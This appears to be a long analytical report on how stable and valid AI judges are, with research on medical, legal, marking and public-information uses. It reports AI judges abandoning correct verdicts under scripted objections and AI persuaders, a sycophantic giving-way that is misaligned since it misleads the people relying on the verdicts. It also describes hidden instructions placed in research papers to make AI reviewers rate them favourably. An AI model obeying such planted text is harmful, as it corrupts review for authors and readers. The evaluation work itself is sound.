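| Three invented reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Scripts in turn | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
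| AI persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

In the study's headline results, judges changed 25–71% of verdicts under scripted objections and 62–91% when they faced an AI persuader. The first range matches only the results for the invented reviewers on two-way scales, where the average judge changed 25% of verdicts on toxic text and 71% on AI-written text. The lowest figure for any script and task was 2.2%. The second range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. Individually, GPT-5.4 changed 62% of verdicts from other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 47% and Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 36%.

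AI judges that kept their verdicts under repetition did not necessarily keep them in an argument. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts in the mildest tests but nearly half of them under pressure. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed the most in the mildest tests but the fewest under pressure, about 19% on average. GPT-5 changed the most under pressure, at 58%.

Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro held out best of the judges. They were also the only ones that reasoned before answering, because the researchers left each model on its default setting. Reasoning may therefore explain the ranking better than which company made the model, but this experiment can't separate the two.

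The researchers chose difficult items for most tasks, which raises the rates. To see by how much, they repeated one two-way safety task with ordinary items. The invented reviewers then changed 16.3% of verdicts instead of 29.0%, and the other scripts also had less effect. But at least one AI persuader still succeeded on 70.3% of items, almost the same as before. This is good evidence that persuaders can overturn easy verdicts too, although it covers only one task.

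The study did not test people, but a human moderator might also give way if three colleagues disagreed, and would often be right to do so. Giving way was a mistake in this experiment partly because the reviewers were invented. The judges also changed their verdicts more often on items that human annotators had disagreed about. On the two-way safety task with invented reviewers, they changed 37.0% of their verdicts on those items, compared with 26.6% on the others. Some of the instability therefore comes from unclear cases.

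Most AI judges give one verdict and never receive a reply, so the 2–9% range applies to them. The higher figures matter when people can appeal, for example when someone whose post has been removed asks an AI moderator to reconsider. That person could easily have another AI write the appeal.

### Whether pressure makes verdicts worse

Where the correct verdict was known, 56–63% of the changes AI judges made under scripted objections were from right to wrong. The share was 70% when an AI persuader argued with them. *Jagged Judges* concludes that judges' tendency to give way consistently outweighs accurate reassessment. Whether the figures support that conclusion depends on how often the judges were right to begin with.

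Suppose a two-way judge is right on a share a of N items and then changes a random share f of its verdicts without considering the arguments. It makes aNf corrupting flips and (1 − a)Nf corrective ones, so the corrupting share is

aNf / (aNf + (1 − a)Nf) = a

If a judge flipped its verdicts at random, the share of flips that went from right to wrong would match its starting accuracy. That share would be 60% for a judge that started at 60% accuracy, which is in the middle of the reported range, and 80% for one that started at 80%.

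We can also work backwards. If s is the reported share of flips that are corrupting, and h and b are again the corrupting and corrective flip rates, then

b/h = a(1 − s) / ((1 − a)s)

| Starting accuracy | b/h if 60% of flips are corrupting | b/h if 70% of flips are corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.67 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 6.00 | 3.86 |

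If the judges began at 80% accuracy, they were 2.7 times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one under scripted objections. That would mean they used the arguments quite well, but still abandoned more right verdicts than wrong ones because they started with four times as many. If they began at 50%, they were more likely to abandon right verdicts than wrong ones, which would be much more worrying. The starting accuracy could plausibly be low because the items were hard.

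The practical damage is the same either way. On a two-way task, if the invented reviewers change 43.5% of verdicts and 60% of those changes are from right to wrong, accuracy falls by about 9 points. If an AI persuader changes 54.5% and 70% of those changes are from right to wrong, it falls by about 22 points. The study's claim that this kind of pressure makes verdicts worse overall is therefore correct, but its results don't show that the judges can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The objector always opposed the judge's verdict, as in Tang and Lin's experiments, whereas real appeals are more useful if people appeal mainly against mistakes.

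### Steady judges that are wrong

A judge can be consistent without measuring what it is supposed to measure (validity), just as a bathroom scale can read five kilos too high every time. The clearest example from Norman and colleagues is Qwen 3 8B, a small model. A researcher who only repeated the same prompt would have thought it the most reliable judge in the study, because on MT-Bench it had the highest agreement with itself of any judge tested for this, at 0.99 out of 1. But on JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts.

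Agreement with people or with an answer key is a better test, but the raw percentage can mislead. If 95% of posts are harmless, a program that labels everything harmless agrees with the key 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the program that calls everything harmless, pₒ and pₑ are both 95%, so kappa is 0. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B chose the right answer 64.5% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.88.

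Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34–41 points higher than kappa for all 21 judges. They attribute this to chance agreement of about one in three, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. But if chance agreement were one in three, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the roughly 0.48 they report. More likely, their raw percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them.

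Suppose people prefer A in 400 pairs, prefer B in 400 and call 200 a tie. A judge that never declares a tie matches their preference in 680 of the 800 pairs with a winner, or 85%. If it chooses A and B equally often, its observed agreement over all 1,000 pairs is 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47. Most of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.47 would then come from the judge's failure to recognise ties rather than from lucky guessing.

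A judge's ranking also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which mainly tests whether a judge shares people's tastes, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which mainly tests whether it can recognise a correct answer. A company that needs a judge to check facts would learn little from MT-Bench.

Item response theory offers a more detailed diagnosis. Exam boards use this family of statistical models to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to separate the quality of the work from the behaviour of the judge. The chance that a judge gives at least score k is

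P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

In this formula, θ is the quality of the work and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher. The researchers tried an original prompt and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version had its own α and thresholds, but the quality of each piece of work stayed the same. A new wording that raises all the thresholds, for example, makes the judge stricter.

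An AI judge has to pass two checks. Its measurements should vary by less than 10% between wordings, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect differences between pieces of work. GPT-4o passed both when rating summaries for relevance (5% and 92%) but failed the first when rating them for coherence (29%). Gemini 2.5 passed the first check when judging whether summaries were consistent with their source (7%) but failed the second (55%). Better wording might help GPT-4o with coherence but probably wouldn't solve Gemini's problem.

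A low result on the second check can also mean that the pieces of work hardly differ. "Quality" here means whatever best explains the judge's own scores, so a judge with a bias towards length like the one in Kishore's simulation could pass both checks. Choi and colleagues therefore add a later stage that compares the judge's estimates with human ones.

### Edits that should and should not change the score

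A more direct way to test validity is to edit the work so that the correct verdict changes. The Judge Reliability Harness, free software from the research organisation RAND, makes such edits alongside others that should not affect the verdict. It can rewrite a good response so that it breaks the rubric, or keep the content and change only the layout, wording or length. A person can review each edit before the test begins.

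In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over the four models. FORTRESS and HarmBench are about harmful responses, and PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6.

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
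|---|---|---|---|
| None (same text repeated) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Label reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrases do, but their results make this doubtful. On the essays, judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed, so similarly low rates after layout changes are not evidence that layout matters. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted judges more than any layout change did. Only HarmBench clearly fits the conclusion, and each benchmark used 10 to 16 original items, so a few different verdicts could reverse the pattern.

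The last row is more worrying because, on FORTRESS, the judges got only half of the verdicts right after an edit that should have reversed them. A judge that ignored the content of a response would pass every other test in the table if its first verdict was right.

The software can also edit records of AI agents at work. The researchers added violations to 16 such records, and human reviewers corrected most of the edits. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 of the 16, and the other three judges caught 14 each.

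### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, a company can average the scores of several, which helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose each of m judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

An average of n fully independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

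n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges count as | 9 judges count as | 100 judges count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges count as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges can count as more than two. The formula is exact for averaged scores but only a rough guide for majority votes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided about two votes' worth of independent information. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.44 for that result.

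The best panel of three judges was right on 90.6% of the agent records, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. Choosing models from different companies may help, but it doesn't guarantee different weaknesses. In *Jagged Judges*, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and GPT-5.2 were vulnerable to similar kinds of pressure, while Google's two models differed more from each other than any other pair did.

A panel also helps find doubtful cases. In the same study, the size of the majority among the nine judges predicted which verdicts would later change under pressure better than asking one judge repeatedly did (average absolute correlations of 0.59 and 0.42). A person who decides the split cases may add more information than another AI judge would. If the AI judges' errors are correlated at 0.5, nine of them provide as much information as 1.80 independent judges. A tenth would raise that to 1.82, while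 an equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the panel's could raise it to 2.8.

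## Medicine, law, marking and public information

The AI judges in those experiments mostly assessed items that researchers had tidied up. Patients, litigants, students and voters bring messier material, and somebody acts on the answer. How far a test score applies to them depends on which conditions vary in real use but were fixed in the test.

### Reworded patients

Leading models now do very well on written medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's licensing exam. But unlike a person with chest pain, an exam question gives the relevant facts in medical terms and usually lists the possible answers.

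Alkaeed and colleagues used the 1,761 medical rewordings that had passed their checks to test 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and dataset, 7–17% of rewordings changed the answer. On 15–37% of questions, a model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones had the worst effects. Models with extra medical training were no more consistent overall.

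Both ends of the 15–37% range come from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The steadiest model got only 29% right in the original wording, when guessing would get 20%, so most of its consistent answers were wrong. The least steady model was also the most accurate, at 72%. Some of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory, as a hospital running one on its own computers might do. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B raised its share of unstable questions on the easier dataset from 12% at full precision to 20%, although compression made some other models look steadier.

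The other rewording study from 2026 is much weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions, and reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed. Those figures closely match the paper's rates of valid replies, so they may not measure correct diagnoses. The rewording software could also change the meaning, for example by replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

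Newer and larger models do far better, at least when they get the whole case at once. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, including very polite, anxious, dialectal and poorly educated. In Chinese, accuracy across the styles ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The English results were similar.

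With averages this high, few cases can switch between right and wrong when the style changes. If a model is right on 98% of cases in each of six styles, at most 12% of cases can be wrong in at least one style, so strict accuracy is at least 88%. The true figure is probably much higher, because the same hard cases tend to go wrong in each style. Xia also compared Gemini 4 Carbon's diagnoses in the neutral and poorly educated styles. The text of the main diagnosis differed in 22 of the 400 cases, and only in detail.

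Xia's other main measure is less convincing. The paper calls it semantic similarity, but it counts the words two replies share, so it could miss a change to one crucial word. The cases were also easy, because they covered 35 common conditions and the prompt named the hospital department, which rules out most diagnoses. Xia accepts that the result may not hold for rare conditions, incomplete information or conversations, where a patient's way of speaking can change what the model asks next.

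Smaller models remain sensitive to who is speaking. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that 12 open models with up to 24 billion parameters lost about ten points when the case was written in a patient's voice instead of a clinician's. Having the models restate the account as a clinical case before answering halved the loss, but they often invented details in the restatement. Image models are also sensitive to wording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing questions about pathology slides changed 8–23% of four systems' answers, though their accuracy stayed the same.

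Doctors' judgements also vary with wording, so it helps to test doctors and models on the same material. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five older models whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit or needed a test. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. When the patient's account became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's agreement fell by 10.1 percentage points.

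Some of those rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across four kinds of rewording, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians' agreement rose by 0.8. This comparison favours the physicians because it includes only cases on which they had been steady. Even so, it is decent evidence that these models reacted to details that most doctors ignored.

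When a medical decision depends on a patient's values, recent models seem to follow the content of the case rather than its wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the value-laden phrases in clinical dilemmas given to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' decisions changed sharply only when the rewording reversed what the patient wanted.

### None of the other answers

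In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions, left the cases unchanged, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
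| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions. A model can answer the original by recognising the best option, but in the altered version it has to be confident enough to reject every option offered. Medical exams usually ask for the most likely diagnosis, so a student who has learned to pick the least bad option would also lose marks. Without human scores on the altered questions, we can't tell how much of the fall is specific to AI.

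The result still matters in practice. If a doctor asks an AI system to choose between three diagnoses and the patient has a fourth disease, a system that nearly always picks from the list will confirm one of the doctor's mistakes. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, which suggests that current models would do better. But *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* found that the same substitution made accuracy collapse, so the problem hasn't disappeared everywhere.

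### When to go to hospital

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%).

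That headline is based on only four cases, covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in four other emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

The responses to the variants depended somewhat on framing. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of the new recommendations were still medically acceptable. More alarmingly, when a prompt described only the symptoms and history of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, all 16 responses included a banner offering crisis help. None included it when the prompt added normal laboratory results, even though these don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide.

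In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one version of each of the 60 cases. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

| Case written as | Answer given as | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
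|---|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | A letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer rules removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The free-text answers that counted as not urgent enough were all classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of them told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or a symptom returned, but AI judges had to reduce each answer to one of four letters. Of all the free-text replies to patients' messages, 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

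The free-text answers may therefore be safer than the 50% suggests. But the study can't show how much safer, because making a model choose a letter may change its advice as well as how that advice is scored. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 runs when it could write freely.

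Newer models still differ a good deal. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found too little urgency in 8% of answers to high-risk respiratory questions from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. None of these tests could show whether a patient would answer the model's questions or follow its advice.

### Where the public lost the information

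In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

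When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message gave the model only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and many people did not include it in their final answer. So about half of the fall from 95% to 34% happened before the model had named a relevant condition, and about half afterwards.

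Wording also affected the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

All three models are now old. Current models may recover more of what patients leave out, because their replies can include questions. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, 37% of free-text replies to patients contained at least one. Such questions would not help a person who receives three suggestions and can't tell which is right. A test of the model alone can't detect this problem, however realistic the test's wording is.

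### Trials in working clinics

AI may help more when the user is a health worker. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. The doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

The largest tests in ordinary care come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, where a model checks clinicians' notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. GPT-4.1 also judged visits from the same study, and its ratings favoured the tool more than the physicians' did, showing a 22%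 reduction in treatment errors.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o according to Michigan Public (2026). Reviewers rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a worthwhile benefit, but the trial didn't establish one.

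The tool seemed safe and cost about four US cents per patient. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Like the British volunteers, clinicians often did not use good advice. They followed it fully in only 20% of those visits, and the panel thought their decision to follow or ignore it was justified in 28%.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Nigeria in which health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a model. A physician examined the same patient separately and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found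 little or no improvement.

This is a reason for caution about most of the evidence in medicine. A reviewer who has only the notes can't see what the health worker failed to ask or record, and a language model is very good at making notes read well. Missing information was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The health workers were also barely better than chance at identifying the helpful recommendations.

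The strongest case for using AI in clinics is therefore as a cheap second check that catches some errors and rarely does harm. No trial cited here shows that AI can safely replace the person who examines the patient.

### Law

In medicine, most changes of framing are accidental, but in a lawsuit each side pays someone to frame the facts in its favour. An AI assessor that is swayed by wording therefore gives an advantage to the side that can afford better wording.

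Some American judges have consulted chatbots about what ordinary people mean by a phrase in a law or contract. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals court judge, asked three chatbots ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The replies differed slightly in wording but agreed in substance, which Newsom found reassuring. But he used the same wording each time, so his test couldn't show how the replies would change if a lawyer for one side had written the question.

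*Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested models on insurance disputes in which the answer depends on how an ordinary reader would understand the policy. Earlier researchers had collected the public's views on these disputes. Changing the format of the question could lead the same model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's, and the correlation varied widely between models and versions of the question.

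Ordinary meaning is unusually hard to judge because people disagree about it too. If half of the public think an insurance policy covers a stolen satnav and half don't, either answer is defensible, and a model that is nearly undecided will easily switch between them. A judge who asked the model only once would get a clear answer but no indication of how close the question was.

Models can give unstable answers to hard legal questions even when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) drew 500 questions from real cases and asked each one 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on about 11% of them, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50%. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier.

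*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied independently in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect on them. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, as it had been of law students. Instructions designed to make the model decide more like the judges didn't work.

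If sympathy for the defendant is legally irrelevant and precedent matters, GPT-4o passed both an invariance test and a directional test, and the court judges failed both. Many lawyers would object that the court judges were exercising judgement, and that a system which ignores the defendant as a person will apply a bad precedent as readily as a good one. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, which describes the difference without settling who was right. The evidence about human judges is also limited, because it comes from 31 court judges and one case.

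A newer model, GPT-5, was even more formalist. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used an experiment about which state's law governs a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for federal judges. Together, the experiments suggest that models apply clear rules very consistently but become erratic when a rule is vague. Unfortunately, disputes with a clear answer are the most likely to settle before reaching court.

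### Marking and peer review

An examiner's mark has no outcome to check it against, so researchers usually compare AI marks with human ones. *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (Tate, Steiss and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's scores with human scores on about 1,800 school essays. On a six-point scale, ChatGPT gave the same score as a human marker about 40% of the time, while two humans agreed about 50% of the time. It was within one point on 76–89% of essays, depending on the batch. This level of agreement is good enough for feedback on a draft, but it makes using ChatGPT to decide who passes risky.

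Agreement can also hide a consistent bias. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on more than 13,000 essays. GPT-4o's average was 2.8, and the human average was 3.7. An exam board could correct for that by adding 0.9 to every score. But the gap was 1.1 points for Asian American students, so their marks would still average about 0.2 points below the human ones. The researchers could not explain the larger gap, and the human marks may have been biased too.

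More detailed marking instructions don't reliably make AI marking more accurate. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring Using Large Language Models?*, Yoshida (2025) gave four small or older models a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three of the models marked about as accurately with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric became more detailed. An exam board therefore can't assume that a rubric written to help human markers agree will also help a model.

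British exam bodies have been cautious about AI marking. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. For coursework, the body that represents Britain's main exam boards requires a person to read all of the work and decide the mark, whatever an AI tool suggests. Texas has been less cautious, and in late 2023 it began using software to score most written answers in its state tests and sending about a quarter to people.

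Scientific conferences face the same choice with peer review. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's comments on papers with those of human reviewers in *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* For papers in Nature family journals, 31% of GPT-4's points also appeared in a given human review, about the same as the overlap between two humans (29%). This partly reflects how little human reviewers agree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers in 2021, the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them.

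Authors can influence how the task is framed when an AI reviews their paper. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. A human reviewer would not see the hidden text, but it becomes part of the prompt when somebody pastes the paper into a chatbot.

Conference rules on AI reviewing varied in 2026. AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI-written review to each paper, without a score or a recommended decision. ICML, another large AI conference, ran two policies at once. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use models to understand a paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper's merits. ICML then hid its own instructions in the papers to catch people who broke the ban, and rejected 497 submissions linked to reviewers who had. This shows that many reviewers will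 let a model make a judgement they have promised to make themselves.

### The same question every day

Someone who asks a chatbot about voting or benefits normally asks once, so they can't see whether the answer would change if they asked again. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined this. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, staff checked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

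Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one rule for the whole UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

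The results of a daily test need careful interpretation, because an answer should change when the law does. Some questions also leave out details that matter. The correct answer to "Do I need ID to vote?" depends on where the person lives and which election they mean, so a good reply has to ask or list the possibilities. A chatbot's answers may also change from one day to the next because the company has updated the model or a web search returned different pages, and a user can't tell which.

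With only 22 questions, the benchmark is too small to measure how often chatbots are wrong about public matters in general. It shows much more clearly that a chatbot's confident answer today is weak evidence of what it will answer tomorrow. Asking again was enough to get a different answer, whereas the researchers in the UNESCO study of climate questions had to argue with the chatbots.

### Who finds out, and who pays

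The four fields differ in how soon a wrong verdict comes to light, which affects how fast anyone can learn from it.

| Field | When an error comes to light | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | In hours for a missed emergency, in years for a missed cancer, and perhaps never for needless treatment | The patient |
| Law | If the losing side appeals, and then only as another court's opinion | The losing side |
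| Marking and peer review | If somebody asks for a second mark or review | The student or author |
| Public information | As soon as somebody checks an official source | The person who acts on the answer |

Public information is probably checked the least, even though it is the easiest to check, because people use chatbots to avoid looking things up themselves. Medicine has the most reliable feedback, since a patient's recovery doesn't depend on how well the notes are written. This is why the Kenyan trial could find better paperwork without clearly better health. Law and marking have no comparable feedback. A second examiner can disagree with the first, but no later event shows which of them was right, so a bias that human and AI markers share could last for decades.

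In all four fields, the person harmed by an error is rarely the one who chose the system or wrote its instructions. A patient at least controls part of the framing and can try describing the symptoms again in different words. A student whose essay gets a low mark doesn't know what instructions the model received and can't find out whether different wording would have led to a pass.

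## What must be known about failures before a verdict is relied on

A student can't examine the system that marks the essay, so the exam board has to do it before any marks count. The board needs to know the system's failure modes, which are the specific ways it goes wrong, and when each one occurs, how often, and whether it tends to pass bad essays or fail good ones. For example, the system might get about one in six essays wrong when they consist of numbered points, usually by failing good ones. An overall accuracy figure such as 95% doesn't give the board this information.

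The table lists seven things the board should find out, with entries for an imaginary AI judge that passes or fails essays.

| What to find out | Entry for the imaginary judge | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, people and framings covered | Typed essays by native English speakers aged 16, in paragraphs or numbered points | The results may not hold for dictated essays or second-language writers |
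| Error rate in each framing | 2% for paragraphs, 17% for numbered points | The overall rate of 5% hides the higher figure |
| Direction of errors and who is hurt | Four in five errors fail a good essay | A wrong fail usually costs a student more than a wrong pass |
| Warning signs before anyone knows the right answer | 70% of errors fall among the 20% of essays on which several models disagree | The board can send those essays to examiners |
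| What human checkers miss | Examiners who see the judge's verdict correct 40% of its errors | A check adds little if people miss the same cases |
| How far an interested party can move the verdict | Students who argue for ten turns overturn 30% of correct fails | Students will use whatever works |
| Whether the findings survive a change of model | Not tested | The company that runs the model may replace it next month |

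Good results on one subject may not carry over to another. In Elkins and Chun's negation tests, the wording of the question did not change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed an action in medical and legal dilemmas, so its variation index was 0. In financial dilemmas the index was 1.00, the worst possible score. Each subject had only two dilemmas, which is too few to describe a whole field, but an average over all seven subjects would have hidden the contrast.

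The direction of an AI judge's errors can depend on a detail as minor as the rating scale. *Jagged Judges* found that arguing with AI judges tended to push their verdicts one way on a two-way scale and the opposite way on a five-point scale, even when the items were the same. A board that tested a judge on "pass or fail" and then asked it for marks out of five might correct for the wrong bias.

The direction of a judge's mistakes matters because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a board considers a wrong fail five times as bad as a wrong pass. Out of 100 essays, one judge makes four wrong fails and one wrong pass, which is as bad as 21 wrong passes. Another makes one wrong fail and six wrong passes, which is as bad as 11 wrong passes. The board should prefer the second judge, although it makes more mistakes.

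An ordinary error rate also understates how often a determined person can get a wrong verdict. If each of five rewordings has an independent 10% chance of turning a fail into a pass, a student who can try all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵). The board therefore needs to measure the best result an interested party can get, as well as the result for a typical student.

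### What a clean test supports

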